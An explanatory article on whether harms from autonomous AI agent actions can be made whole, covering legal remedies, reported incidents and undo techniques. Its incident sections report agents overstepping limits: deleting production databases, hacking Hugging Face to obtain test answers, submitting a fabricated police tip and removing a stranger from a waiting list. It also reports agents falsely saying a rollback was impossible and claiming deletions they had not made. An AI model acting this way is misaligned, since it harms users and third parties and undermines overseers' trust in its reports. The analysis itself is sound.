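# Can harms from autonomous AI actions be made whole after the fact?

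## What does it mean to make someone whole?

In law, making someone whole means putting them in the position they would have been in had a wrong not happened. Courts mostly do this with money. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, pays for the repair and for a rental in the meantime, which leaves the owner roughly where they started. Payment works well for this kind of damage, but it is less clear that it works for the mistakes of AI agents. An agent can delete a database, publish a private file, send money to a stranger or steer a machine into someone, and payment compensates for only some of the resulting losses.

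An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machines with little or no human approval of each step. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a database query or a payment service. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts agents with generative AI, which tends to produce outputs that a person then acts on.

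The difference between a chatbot's error and an agent's matters for repair because a person may have no chance to intervene before an agent acts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts how an Air Canada customer lost money by relying on wrong information from the airline's chatbot and buying a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The customer made the purchase and could have phoned the airline first. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational. A user can disregard a wrong answer, but correcting the text does not reverse a payment an agent has already made. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, illustrates the same difference with a journalist who could close the window on a misbehaving chatbot and a company founder who learned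 of a deleted database only after the deletion was complete.

How much an agent finishes before anyone checks is partly a choice. The same model can be set to request approval before every payment or to report once a week, and Wang and colleagues found that this setting, fixed at deployment, largely determines what a user can still stop or undo. Commercial incentives favor fewer approval requests. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's competition authority describes a possible shift from using tools to delegating outcomes, including payments, though it found that most deployments so far are cautious and limited in scope.

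An agent cannot own money, and nobody can sue it. Courts instead look for a person or company behind the software, according to an overview in the Solicitors Journal. That will usually be the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which puts the agent into use. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely handle AI harms without a special regime.

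### Two baselines

The classic statement of the rule comes from a dispute over coal. James Livingstone owned an acre and a half near Airdrie, in Scotland, with miners' cottages on it. The Rawyards Coal Company leased the surrounding coal, and everyone concerned, including Livingstone, believed the lease also covered the coal under his plot. By the time they discovered the mistake, the company had cracked the ground under the cottages and had dug out and sold the coal, which could not be put back.

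In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), the House of Lords had to decide how much money would compensate Livingstone for the coal taken from his land. The first judge had awarded him the coal's market price less the cost of mining it. An appeal court reduced the award, and the Lords agreed, because the plot was too small for Livingstone to mine and he could only have sold the coal to a neighbour who had a mine. He received £171 7s 6d, his own expert's estimate of what that sale would have brought, plus £200 for damage to the cottages on the plot.

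Lord Blackburn's general rule was that damages should come as near as possible to the sum that puts the injured party "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. Lord Reed quoted it in the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018) as the general principle for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Damages depend on the victim's own position, which is why it mattered that Livingstone could not have run a mine. Lord Cairns also said that if the coal had been holding up something of peculiar use to the owner, it might have been a benefit "for which no money would compensate him".

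The baseline is different for a broken contract. In *Robinson v. Harman* (1848), Baron Parke said that the victim should be put, "so far as money can do it", in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed. Harman had agreed to lease Robinson a house for 21 years at £110 a year and assured Robinson's solicitor that he alone had the power to do so, but his father's will had left the house to trustees. Harman paid £25 into court and argued that this more than covered Robinson's solicitor's bill of £15 12s 8d. The house was worth considerably more than £110 a year, however, and the jury gave Robinson another £200 for the bargain he had lost. The judges let the verdict stand.

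Tort law compares the victim's position with a world in which the wrong never happened, while contract law compares it with a world in which the promise was kept. Suppose a vendor promises a shop that its agent will cut the shipping bill by $1,000 a month, and the agent does no harm but saves nothing. The shop has lost only the fee compared with a world without the agent, but it is $1,000 a month worse off than the vendor promised. If the agent also cancels good orders and costs the shop $3,000 in profit, that loss counts under both measures. The two measures often agree. Lord Reed's example was medical negligence, where damages do not normally depend on whether the patient was paying privately.

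### What a court can order

Damages are the commonest remedy, but courts have others. Each of these examples involves an agent:

- Return in kind: a supplier sends back money that an agent paid it by mistake.
- Compensatory damages: a deployer pays a shop for the sales it missed while an agent's error kept its website down.
- Injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it: a judge orders a company to disconnect an agent that keeps emailing out a client's files.
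- Giving up profits: a firm whose agent copied a rival's secret price list hands over what it earned by using it.
- Punitive damages: a company pays extra because it knew its agent was draining customers' accounts and left it running.
- Nominal damages: a court awards a token dollar because an agent entered an account without permission, though it changed nothing.

Returning what was taken doesn't always make the owner whole. In a 1914 patent case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, Lord Shaw imagined a man who takes a stable-keeper's idle horse for a ride without asking, brings it back, and says there is no loss because the exercise did the horse good. Courts still make him pay a fair hire fee. A company whose agent borrowed a stranger's idle servers overnight would be making the same bad argument if it said the owner had lost nothing.

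Different ways of measuring the same wrong can also produce very different sums. The 2018 case concerned two people who left a care business, promised not to compete with it, and then competed. One expert put the business's loss at £3.4 million to £4.6 million. Another put the fee it could reasonably have charged for releasing them from the promise at £5.6 million to £6.3 million. The pair had sold their competing company for £12.8 million. Only the first estimate measures loss in the ordinary sense. For a broken contract, English courts make the wrongdoer hand over the profit only in exceptional cases, and the trial judge declined to do so here.

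### Fault and timing

To recover a loss, a victim must show that someone else is liable for it. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. The victim must prove the loss and show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was. The textbook case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, from the 1860s, in which water from a landowner's burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine.

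Suppose a deployer tests its agent, limits its permissions and monitors its logs, but the agent still wipes a customer's records in a way nobody expected. The customer may well bear the loss under a negligence rule, while strict liability places it on the deployer.

Surprise alone is not a complete defence to negligence, however. IMDA's working group noted that courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and give little weight to how it happened. A firm might never expect its trading agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may lose people money. Some members of the group found it useful to compare agents to reservoirs, while others objected to calling an agent a dangerous thing. The Solicitors Journal overview mentions a comparison with animals instead. The keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only for fault or for a danger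 the keeper knew about, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless.

Both kinds of liability are ex post: the duty to pay or repair arises after the harm. Ex ante controls, such as a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve transfers above $5,000, apply before any harm occurs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose another, in which an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to ask which Sarah, how much and why before it touched the payroll system. Such controls slow every transaction they cover, including the many that would have gone fine. Liability is much less of a burden when nothing goes wrong, but it depends on there being something left to repair.

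A contract can combine human review with a right to reverse what an agent did. In one of IMDA's examples, a company lets agents buy goods, has staff review the purchases weekly, and negotiates the right to cancel anything bought within the past week in advance.

### An invoice paid twice

A bookkeeping firm runs an agent that pays its clients' bills. The agent pays a client's $10,000 invoice, gets an error message, and pays it again.

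Agents are known to fail in this way. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted this fault in simulated apps. The agent's action returns a server error that does not reveal whether the action went through, and the agent should check before trying again. Averaged over 16 models, agents mishandled the fault in about half of the runs that contained it, which Lia and Dipta treat as an upper bound. In about 41 percent of the mishandled runs, the action took effect twice; in most of the others, the app refused the repeat. Even among the strongest models, the fault's effect on task completion varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6 percent of its tasks without the fault and 96.2 percent with it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol fell from 92.5 percent to 79.1 percent.

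The supplier notices the extra payment and returns it after 30 days. Meanwhile the client has borrowed $10,000 on a credit line at 6 percent a year, and the bank has charged $25 for the second transfer. The interest comes to $10,000 × 0.06 × 30/365, or $49.32.

| Part of the loss | Amount | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| The second payment | $10,000.00 | The supplier returns it |
| Interest for 30 days | $49.32 | Damages |
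| Bank fee | $25.00 | Damages |
| Full repair | $10,074.32 | |

Once the supplier has returned the $10,000, the client has recovered more than 99 percent of its loss but is still not whole. It can claim the missing $74.32 from the bookkeeping firm, since the supplier did nothing wrong. Both baselines give the same result here, because a firm that had kept its promise or taken care would have paid only once. A judge described a similar remedy in an older case that counsel cited in *Robinson v. Harman*, holding that a buyer whose purchase fell through because the seller lacked good title could expect the deposit back "with interest and costs".

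The sum grows if the month without cash caused further losses. The client's staff might have spent an afternoon chasing the refund, or the client might have had to pass up a cheap lot of stock that it would have resold for a $3,000 profit. These are called consequential losses because they follow from the first loss. The UK Supreme Court distinguishes expenses already incurred, which a claimant can often prove exactly, from profits that might have been made, which a court can only estimate.

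Courts estimate damages even when the evidence is thin, and they can hold missing evidence against a defendant who destroyed it. In a 1721 case, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a shop, which kept the stone and returned only the empty socket. The judge told the jury to value the stone as the finest that would fit, unless the shopkeeper produced the real one. A client whose bookkeeper's AI agent had erased the payment records might ask a court to make a similar assumption.

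### Four questions

The double payment is an easy case because several things went right at once, and any of them could have gone wrong. Four questions sort the easy cases from the hard ones:

1. Can the act be reversed, as when a bank returns a payment or an engineer restores a deleted file?
2. If not, can money replace what the victim lost?
3. Does the law recognise the loss as one that somebody must pay for?
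4. Will someone actually pay?

Each part of a loss has to be considered separately. Reversal undid the $10,000 loss, so only the remaining $74.32 had to be compensated with money. The victim is made whole only if reversal or money is enough for every part, the law recognises any loss that reversal leaves, and someone who can pay does.

A leaked medical file fails the first question once strangers have read it, and may fail the second. The invoice case also becomes hard if the supplier goes bankrupt in the third week, before returning the money. The client still has a valid legal claim to $10,000, but whether it gets the money now depends on the bookkeeping firm's bank balance and insurance coverage.

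## What harm have AI agents done so far, and what was put right?

When an AI agent's mistake has made the news, engineers have usually repaired most of the damage within days, and compensation has played little part. The remaining losses were mostly ones that engineers could not undo, such as a day spent on emergency work or the secrecy of a file that an outsider had already read. The table lists five of the best-documented incidents, plus an older chatbot case for comparison.

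| Incident | What was restored | How long it took | What stayed lost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | The customer's overpayment | About 15 months | The customer's time | Air Canada, C$812 |
| Replit, July 2025 | The deleted records | Less than a week | Working time | Replit offered a refund |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deleted database | About three days | A weekend of emergency work | No known payment |
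| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Servers and credentials | Main repairs within a week | The secrecy of some internal data | No known payment |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Nothing needed restoring | 81 days until the police heard of it | Some staff time | No known payment |
| Australian fitness class, 2026 | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | n/a | A stranger's place on a waiting list | No known payment |

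### A small loss with a clear price

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the only one of the six cases in which a tribunal ordered anyone to pay. Jake Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket to travel to a funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare later. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, awarded him C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the extra fare, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. It also held that chatbots are not separate legal entities, as the law firm Clayton Utz notes in *The Secret Agent*, so Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's mistake.

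Compensation worked well here because the loss was the difference between two fares. But the ruling came about 15 months after Moffatt booked, and many people would not have bothered to pursue a sum that size.

### Deleted data that came back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

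The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it a "one-click restore". The deletion itself therefore put the data in little danger, and the greater risk was that Lemkin would believe the agent and give up.

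Masad also offered Lemkin a refund. Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, he announced that Replit would keep test databases separate from live ones, give the agent access to Replit's documentation on recovery, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

A refund returns the price of the service, which may be much less than the value of the time a customer loses. Lemkin did not say how much his time was worth, and the stakes were fairly low. The Stack questioned the term "production" because the work looked like a pet project.

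PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

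The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

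Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explained in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

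Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so with the delay in place he could probably have recovered the database that afternoon, before any of the rental firms opened on Saturday.

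Recovering the data on Monday did not undo the disruption for the people who had worked without it on Saturday. Railway's post does not mention compensation, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but whether his customers, the rental firms, could sue anyone is a separate question.

Crane and Railway also described the cause differently. The agent had found an access token, a digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete a database. He said Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also blamed Cursor, because the agent had broken the tool's own rule against destructive commands.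 If the data had stayed lost, a court would have had to divide the blame among several companies and put a price on three months of bookings spread across many small firms.

Reports of unrecovered data tend to come from individual users, and often nobody follows them up. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's help forum, johanstivenrengifo described asking Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted the database and a disk that held about 400 megabytes of backups, then set up an empty replacement. The user marked the thread as solved, but nobody had replied to it, and it's unclear whether the backups were recovered. Crane mentions a Cursor user who only wanted an agent to find duplicate articles, but it deleted a dissertation and the computer's operating system. He doesn't say whether the dissertation was recovered.

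### Data that outsiders had read

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

By 16 July, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had rebuilt the affected servers, cancelled and replaced the credentials the agents had reached, and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers download.

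Replacing a stolen password is close to a full repair because the old one stops working, but a copied document stays useful to whoever has it. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's live database. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had also reached customer or partner data.

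The intrusion could have been much more destructive. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

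OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts at four online services other than Hugging Face. They used two of the accounts during the attack and only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners.

Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it. It could not name the model involved when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not publicly identify the models as its own until 21 July. A victim that does not know who is responsible can start repairs at once but cannot ask anyone to pay for them.

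The help OpenAI has made public consisted of joining the investigation and giving Hugging Face's security team access to a programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for cyber security work. OpenAI's statement mentions no payment, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the cost of the clean-up, though its staff worked on it around the clock. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and suggests that they may investigate it under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

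### Small wrongs to strangers

Lemkin and Crane had chosen to use an agent and noticed quickly when it went wrong, but the Philadelphia police had not chosen to involve one. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model in a test that had it interact with randomly selected websites reached a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know something about a case. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police* (Sinkewicz, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5.

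The Philadelphia police department's safeguards flagged the model's fake murder tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such information. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, shut down the testing process and added a new check for future tests. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent the tip. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

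Anthropic turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this incident and others like it had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair as a measure of the loss, which was little more than the time police and city staff spent dealing with the incident. But the loss stayed small largely because of a spam filter. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. If detectives had followed up the tip and raised a family's hopes, it is hard to see what Anthropic could have paid to put that right.

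Some other incidents in Anthropic's review would be easier to repair. In one group, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. If the owner charges a fee, the obvious remedy is to pay it, as with the borrowed horse in Lord Shaw's example.

In the Australian case, if the story is true, someone did lose a place on a waiting list. A man known only as Andrew used an agent built with a tool called OpenClaw to book his gym classes. He asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent removed the person at the top, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked it to undo this, and it replied that it could not add the person back. Information Age reports that Andrew later used the agent to email the booking software's provider about the security flaw, but does not mention anything being done for the other gym-goer.

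An act may be reversible even if the agent that took it can't reverse it. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. Andrew's agent may have been right that it lacked the access to put the name back, but someone at the gym could perhaps have done it in a minute. The gym would first have needed to be told whose name was missing, and the person who lost the place may never have known that an agent was involved.

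### The limits of incident databases

Incident databases that collect cases like these are useful for seeing what kinds of things go wrong, but much less useful for working out how much victims lost in the end. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about each incident under a short AI-written summary. One entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), presents the gym story as fact.

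The evidence for this incident is thin. The story rests on what Andrew told ABC News, and he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Information Age reported considerable public scepticism for that reason. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accepted that an agent could do this, but said that the latest models from the top developers usually refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued advice about the incident, but it also relied on the ABC's report (ASD, 2026). The government notice, a database entry and several articles about the case all trace back to Andrew's account.

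The reported harm also seems to have grown as people retold the story. In ASD's notice, the other customer lost a place on a waiting list. In the OECD's entry, the agent cancelled a reservation, and in Axios's summary, it bumped someone from the class itself.

Databases can also omit a repair that comes after the first news reports. In November 2026, more than six months after Railway had recovered the data, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still described "significant data loss". It also said the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane had written that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion, but by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records. The entry has labels for the industry, the type of harm and who was affected, but none for what anyone restored or paid. A researcher who added up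 entries like it would count PocketOS as a permanent loss.

Users' reports can also overstate the harm. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's forum, danniel-porto (2026) reported losing everything and having no backup. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots marked both the deletion and the new volume as "Discarded", so the agent's changes had never taken effect.

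The count also misses harms that nobody notices. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that began as early as April. PBS reported that two of the three told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity. Organisations that do not know about an intrusion will not seek compensation for it. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and afterwards widened the search to about 481 million. Few businesses that use agents keep records on that scale or have much reason to search them for harm to others.

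Publicity skews the record as well. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the AI companies' disclosures were responsible but were also "highly effective hype marketing", because they showed off what the models could do. A mundane error, such as an agent paying an invoice twice, impresses nobody and is unlikely to be publicised. Mundane errors that were fully repaired may well be the most common, yet they are the least likely to appear in a database. Nobody can work out how often agents cause harm from a collection of incidents, even one as large as the 695 that Wang and colleagues studied, without also counting the tasks that went well.

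Payments are even harder to see. Moffatt's award is public because a tribunal made it. But if a hosting company credits a customer's account, or two firms settle confidentially, outsiders may hear about the loss and never learn that anyone paid for it. So the lack of any known payment to PocketOS or Hugging Face is only weak evidence that they bore the whole cost themselves.

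## How much of what an agent does can be undone?

Engineers can undo most of what an AI agent does inside a computer system if someone kept a copy of the earlier state. Actions are much harder to undo once they have reached other people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 percent of its models' actions were irreversible. But a busy agent takes thousands of actions, and many reversible errors stay in place anyway.

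*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring something exactly as it was. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair must already have the power to restore it, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The agent that took a stranger off the gym's waiting list apparently failed the second condition, because it lacked the power to put the name back.

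### Copies, delays and cancellations

The simplest way to undo something is to roll back to a snapshot, a saved copy of a file, a database or a whole machine. This also erases every change made since the copy, including those that had nothing to do with the mistake. PocketOS's old backup, for example, was missing three months of bookings.

In a small test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring a snapshot from before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the colleague's, in all four versions of the test. A merge, which compares versions of the file and removes only the agent's change, kept the colleague's work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

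A rollback also requires a surviving copy of the data. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wanted to clear one project's cache, but Google's coding agent, Antigravity, erased an entire drive partition. The agent's command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. Even closing a browser tab can destroy work. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, all three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

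Another approach is to delay the effect. A recycle bin keeps a deleted file for a while, and some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks send. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. Until the delay runs out, the user can simply cancel the action. Delay suits deletions well because storing data for two more days costs little. It doesn't suit an emergency alert, which has to go out immediately, and it doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake in time.

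The third technique cancels a completed step with a new one. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed it in *Sagas* (1987) for database jobs that ran for hours and locked records other people needed. They proposed splitting such a job, which they called a saga, into steps that each finish and release their records. Each step comes with a compensating transaction that cancels its effect.

A compensating transaction reverses only the saga's own change rather than restoring the old data, because other people may have changed the data since. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other customers then book, making 83. Restoring the old count of 80 would lose those customers' bookings. Subtracting one gives the correct total of 82.

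If a saga's steps are T1, T2 and so on, and their compensating transactions are C1, C2 and so on, the system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds, or the system cancels the completed steps in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Imagine an agent that books a trip to a one-day course. The flight costs $420 and is fully refundable if cancelled the same day. The hotel charges $300 and keeps $60 if the guest cancels. The course costs $150, but it turns out to be full.

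| Step | What happens | Traveller's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The agent books the flight | $420 |
| T2 | The agent books the hotel | $720 |
| T3 | The course booking fails, at no charge | $720 |
| C2 | The agent cancels the hotel and gets $240 back | $480 |
| C1 | The agent cancels the flight and gets $420 back | $60 |

The saga worked as designed, but the traveller still lost $60. If the agent had tried to book the course first, the failure would have cost nothing, so it makes sense to leave the steps that are expensive to cancel until last. Garcia-Molina and Salem also let a program try an alternative step, such as booking a different course, before it gives up on the whole trip.

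Cancelling can fail too. If the hotel's website rejects the cancellation, the agent can neither finish booking the trip nor fully undo the bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested writing a backup version of each compensating step, or having a programmer fix the problem by hand. They admitted that the manual fix was inelegant, but thought it practical.

### When an action reaches other people

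Garcia-Molina and Salem cited firing a missile as an action that a program may be unable to undo. They suggested following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem. The second letter may prevent further harm, but the recipient has still read the first and may have acted on it.

Suppose a wholesaler's agent emails a café a price list with the coffee priced far too low, and the café turns down another supplier's offer that afternoon. The wholesaler sends a correction the next morning, but by then the other supplier has sold its stock. Restoring the wholesaler's database from a backup would not bring that offer back. If the agent had also attached the wholesaler's customer list by mistake, the café's owner would still know who was on it after the correction.

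Researchers disagree about whether deleting a sent message counts as undoing it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for an agent with an undo button, gives deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Deletion works if nobody has read the message yet, but an agent often can't tell whether anyone has, so it seems safer to treat sending as irreversible by default.

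For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fell back on limiting what the agent is allowed to do, which they called damage confinement. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza despite the risk of a wrong address but deny it access to the bank account.

### Undo systems for agents

Several newer systems apply the older database techniques to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, logs an agent's actions so that a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse them, latest first. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context (the text the model is working from) along with the files. It also keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use on its next try.

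*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context can always be reset, because it is only data, while changes to the outside world can be only partly rolled back.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and combines copies with delays. The agent's file edits go into a separate working copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task at once. If the task passes, Cordon applies the edits and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

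Checking the whole task can catch problems that don't show up in any single step. For example, an agent might read an error log, summarise it and post the summary to colleagues. Each step is normal, but if the log contained a secret key, the summary may contain it too.

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each led an unprotected agent to carry out a harmful action. Stand-ins for existing defences blocked the action in 14 tasks, and Cordon blocked it in all 45. The same team designed the tasks and the stand-ins, so the gap might be smaller in an independent test. Cordon's score also measures prevention, since the harmful actions never took effect.

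The test of actual undoing was smaller, with 15 runs of five scripted failures, all involving local files. In all 15, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to resume. The best method using Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, did so in 12, because Git did not restore some file permissions.

Cordon cannot take back a message or payment after releasing it. It can then only keep records that help people investigate and compensate. It also cannot guarantee undoing what an agent does through unsupported plugins, or through tools whose effects it cannot observe. When the test setup approved every risky task, the protection increased the average task time from 26 seconds to 31.

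Few agents support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, calls it "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still. Poor record-keeping is part of the reason. If an agent acts on a false memory and nobody logs which actions depended on it, nobody will know which ones to repair.

### Can agents fix their own mistakes?

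An agent is often the first in a position to fix its own mistake, but current models are bad at this. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated phone, banking and everyday apps. In one, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system reported success. The study then had 12 models take over right after such errors.

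A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, left other protected data intact, finished the task and, if there was a user, told them about the mistake. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely 16 percent of the time without help and 27 percent with a repair plan. Across all 12 models, the rates were about 2 percent and 5 percent. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or even where it was, barely helped.

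Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the errors were impossible to correct with the tools available, and they could not determine whether another 57 could be corrected. They had found and tested a fix for each of the remaining 57. On the errors with a tested fix that GPT-6.1-sol faced, it completed 54 percent of recoveries with a plan. Twelve of the 57 errors with a tested fix were not corrected by any model in any run.

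Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and these trail the best commercial models, so the averages probably understate what the strongest agents can do. The impossibility proofs apply only to the simulated tools, so a person with wider access might still find a fix.

Catching a mistake sooner doesn't always help. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the errors step by step to see when a fix stopped being possible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the error became unfixable as soon as the agent took the mistaken action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the task.

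A business can also miss the damage if it checks only whether its agent finished the task. In one set of tests, the agent passed the task's own checks in 84 runs, but the original error remained in 40 of them. Some of those 40 runs left a duplicate payment in place.

Agents may also report repairs that they haven't made. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Agents sometimes reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking whether the information was gone.

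*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets a lower standard for success, requiring an agent to reach a safe state in which the harm has been remedied "to the extent possible". That is a sensible goal for an agent during an emergency, but it may leave the victim with a loss.

### What the 0.8 percent figure leaves out

Anthropic's estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Customers' agents made these calls through Anthropic's public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call, using its context, by whether it appeared irreversible, as with an email sent to a customer. To protect privacy, staff did not inspect the underlying data, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

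In a sample that size, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions in a job would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). In practice they probably cluster. Many coding jobs may contain none, while an agent that answers customers might take one in every conversation.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in the sample, and a job with hundreds of small file edits counts hundreds of times. The share of irreversible actions could rise as agents move into other kinds of work. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations, which Anthropic could not tell apart from real actions.

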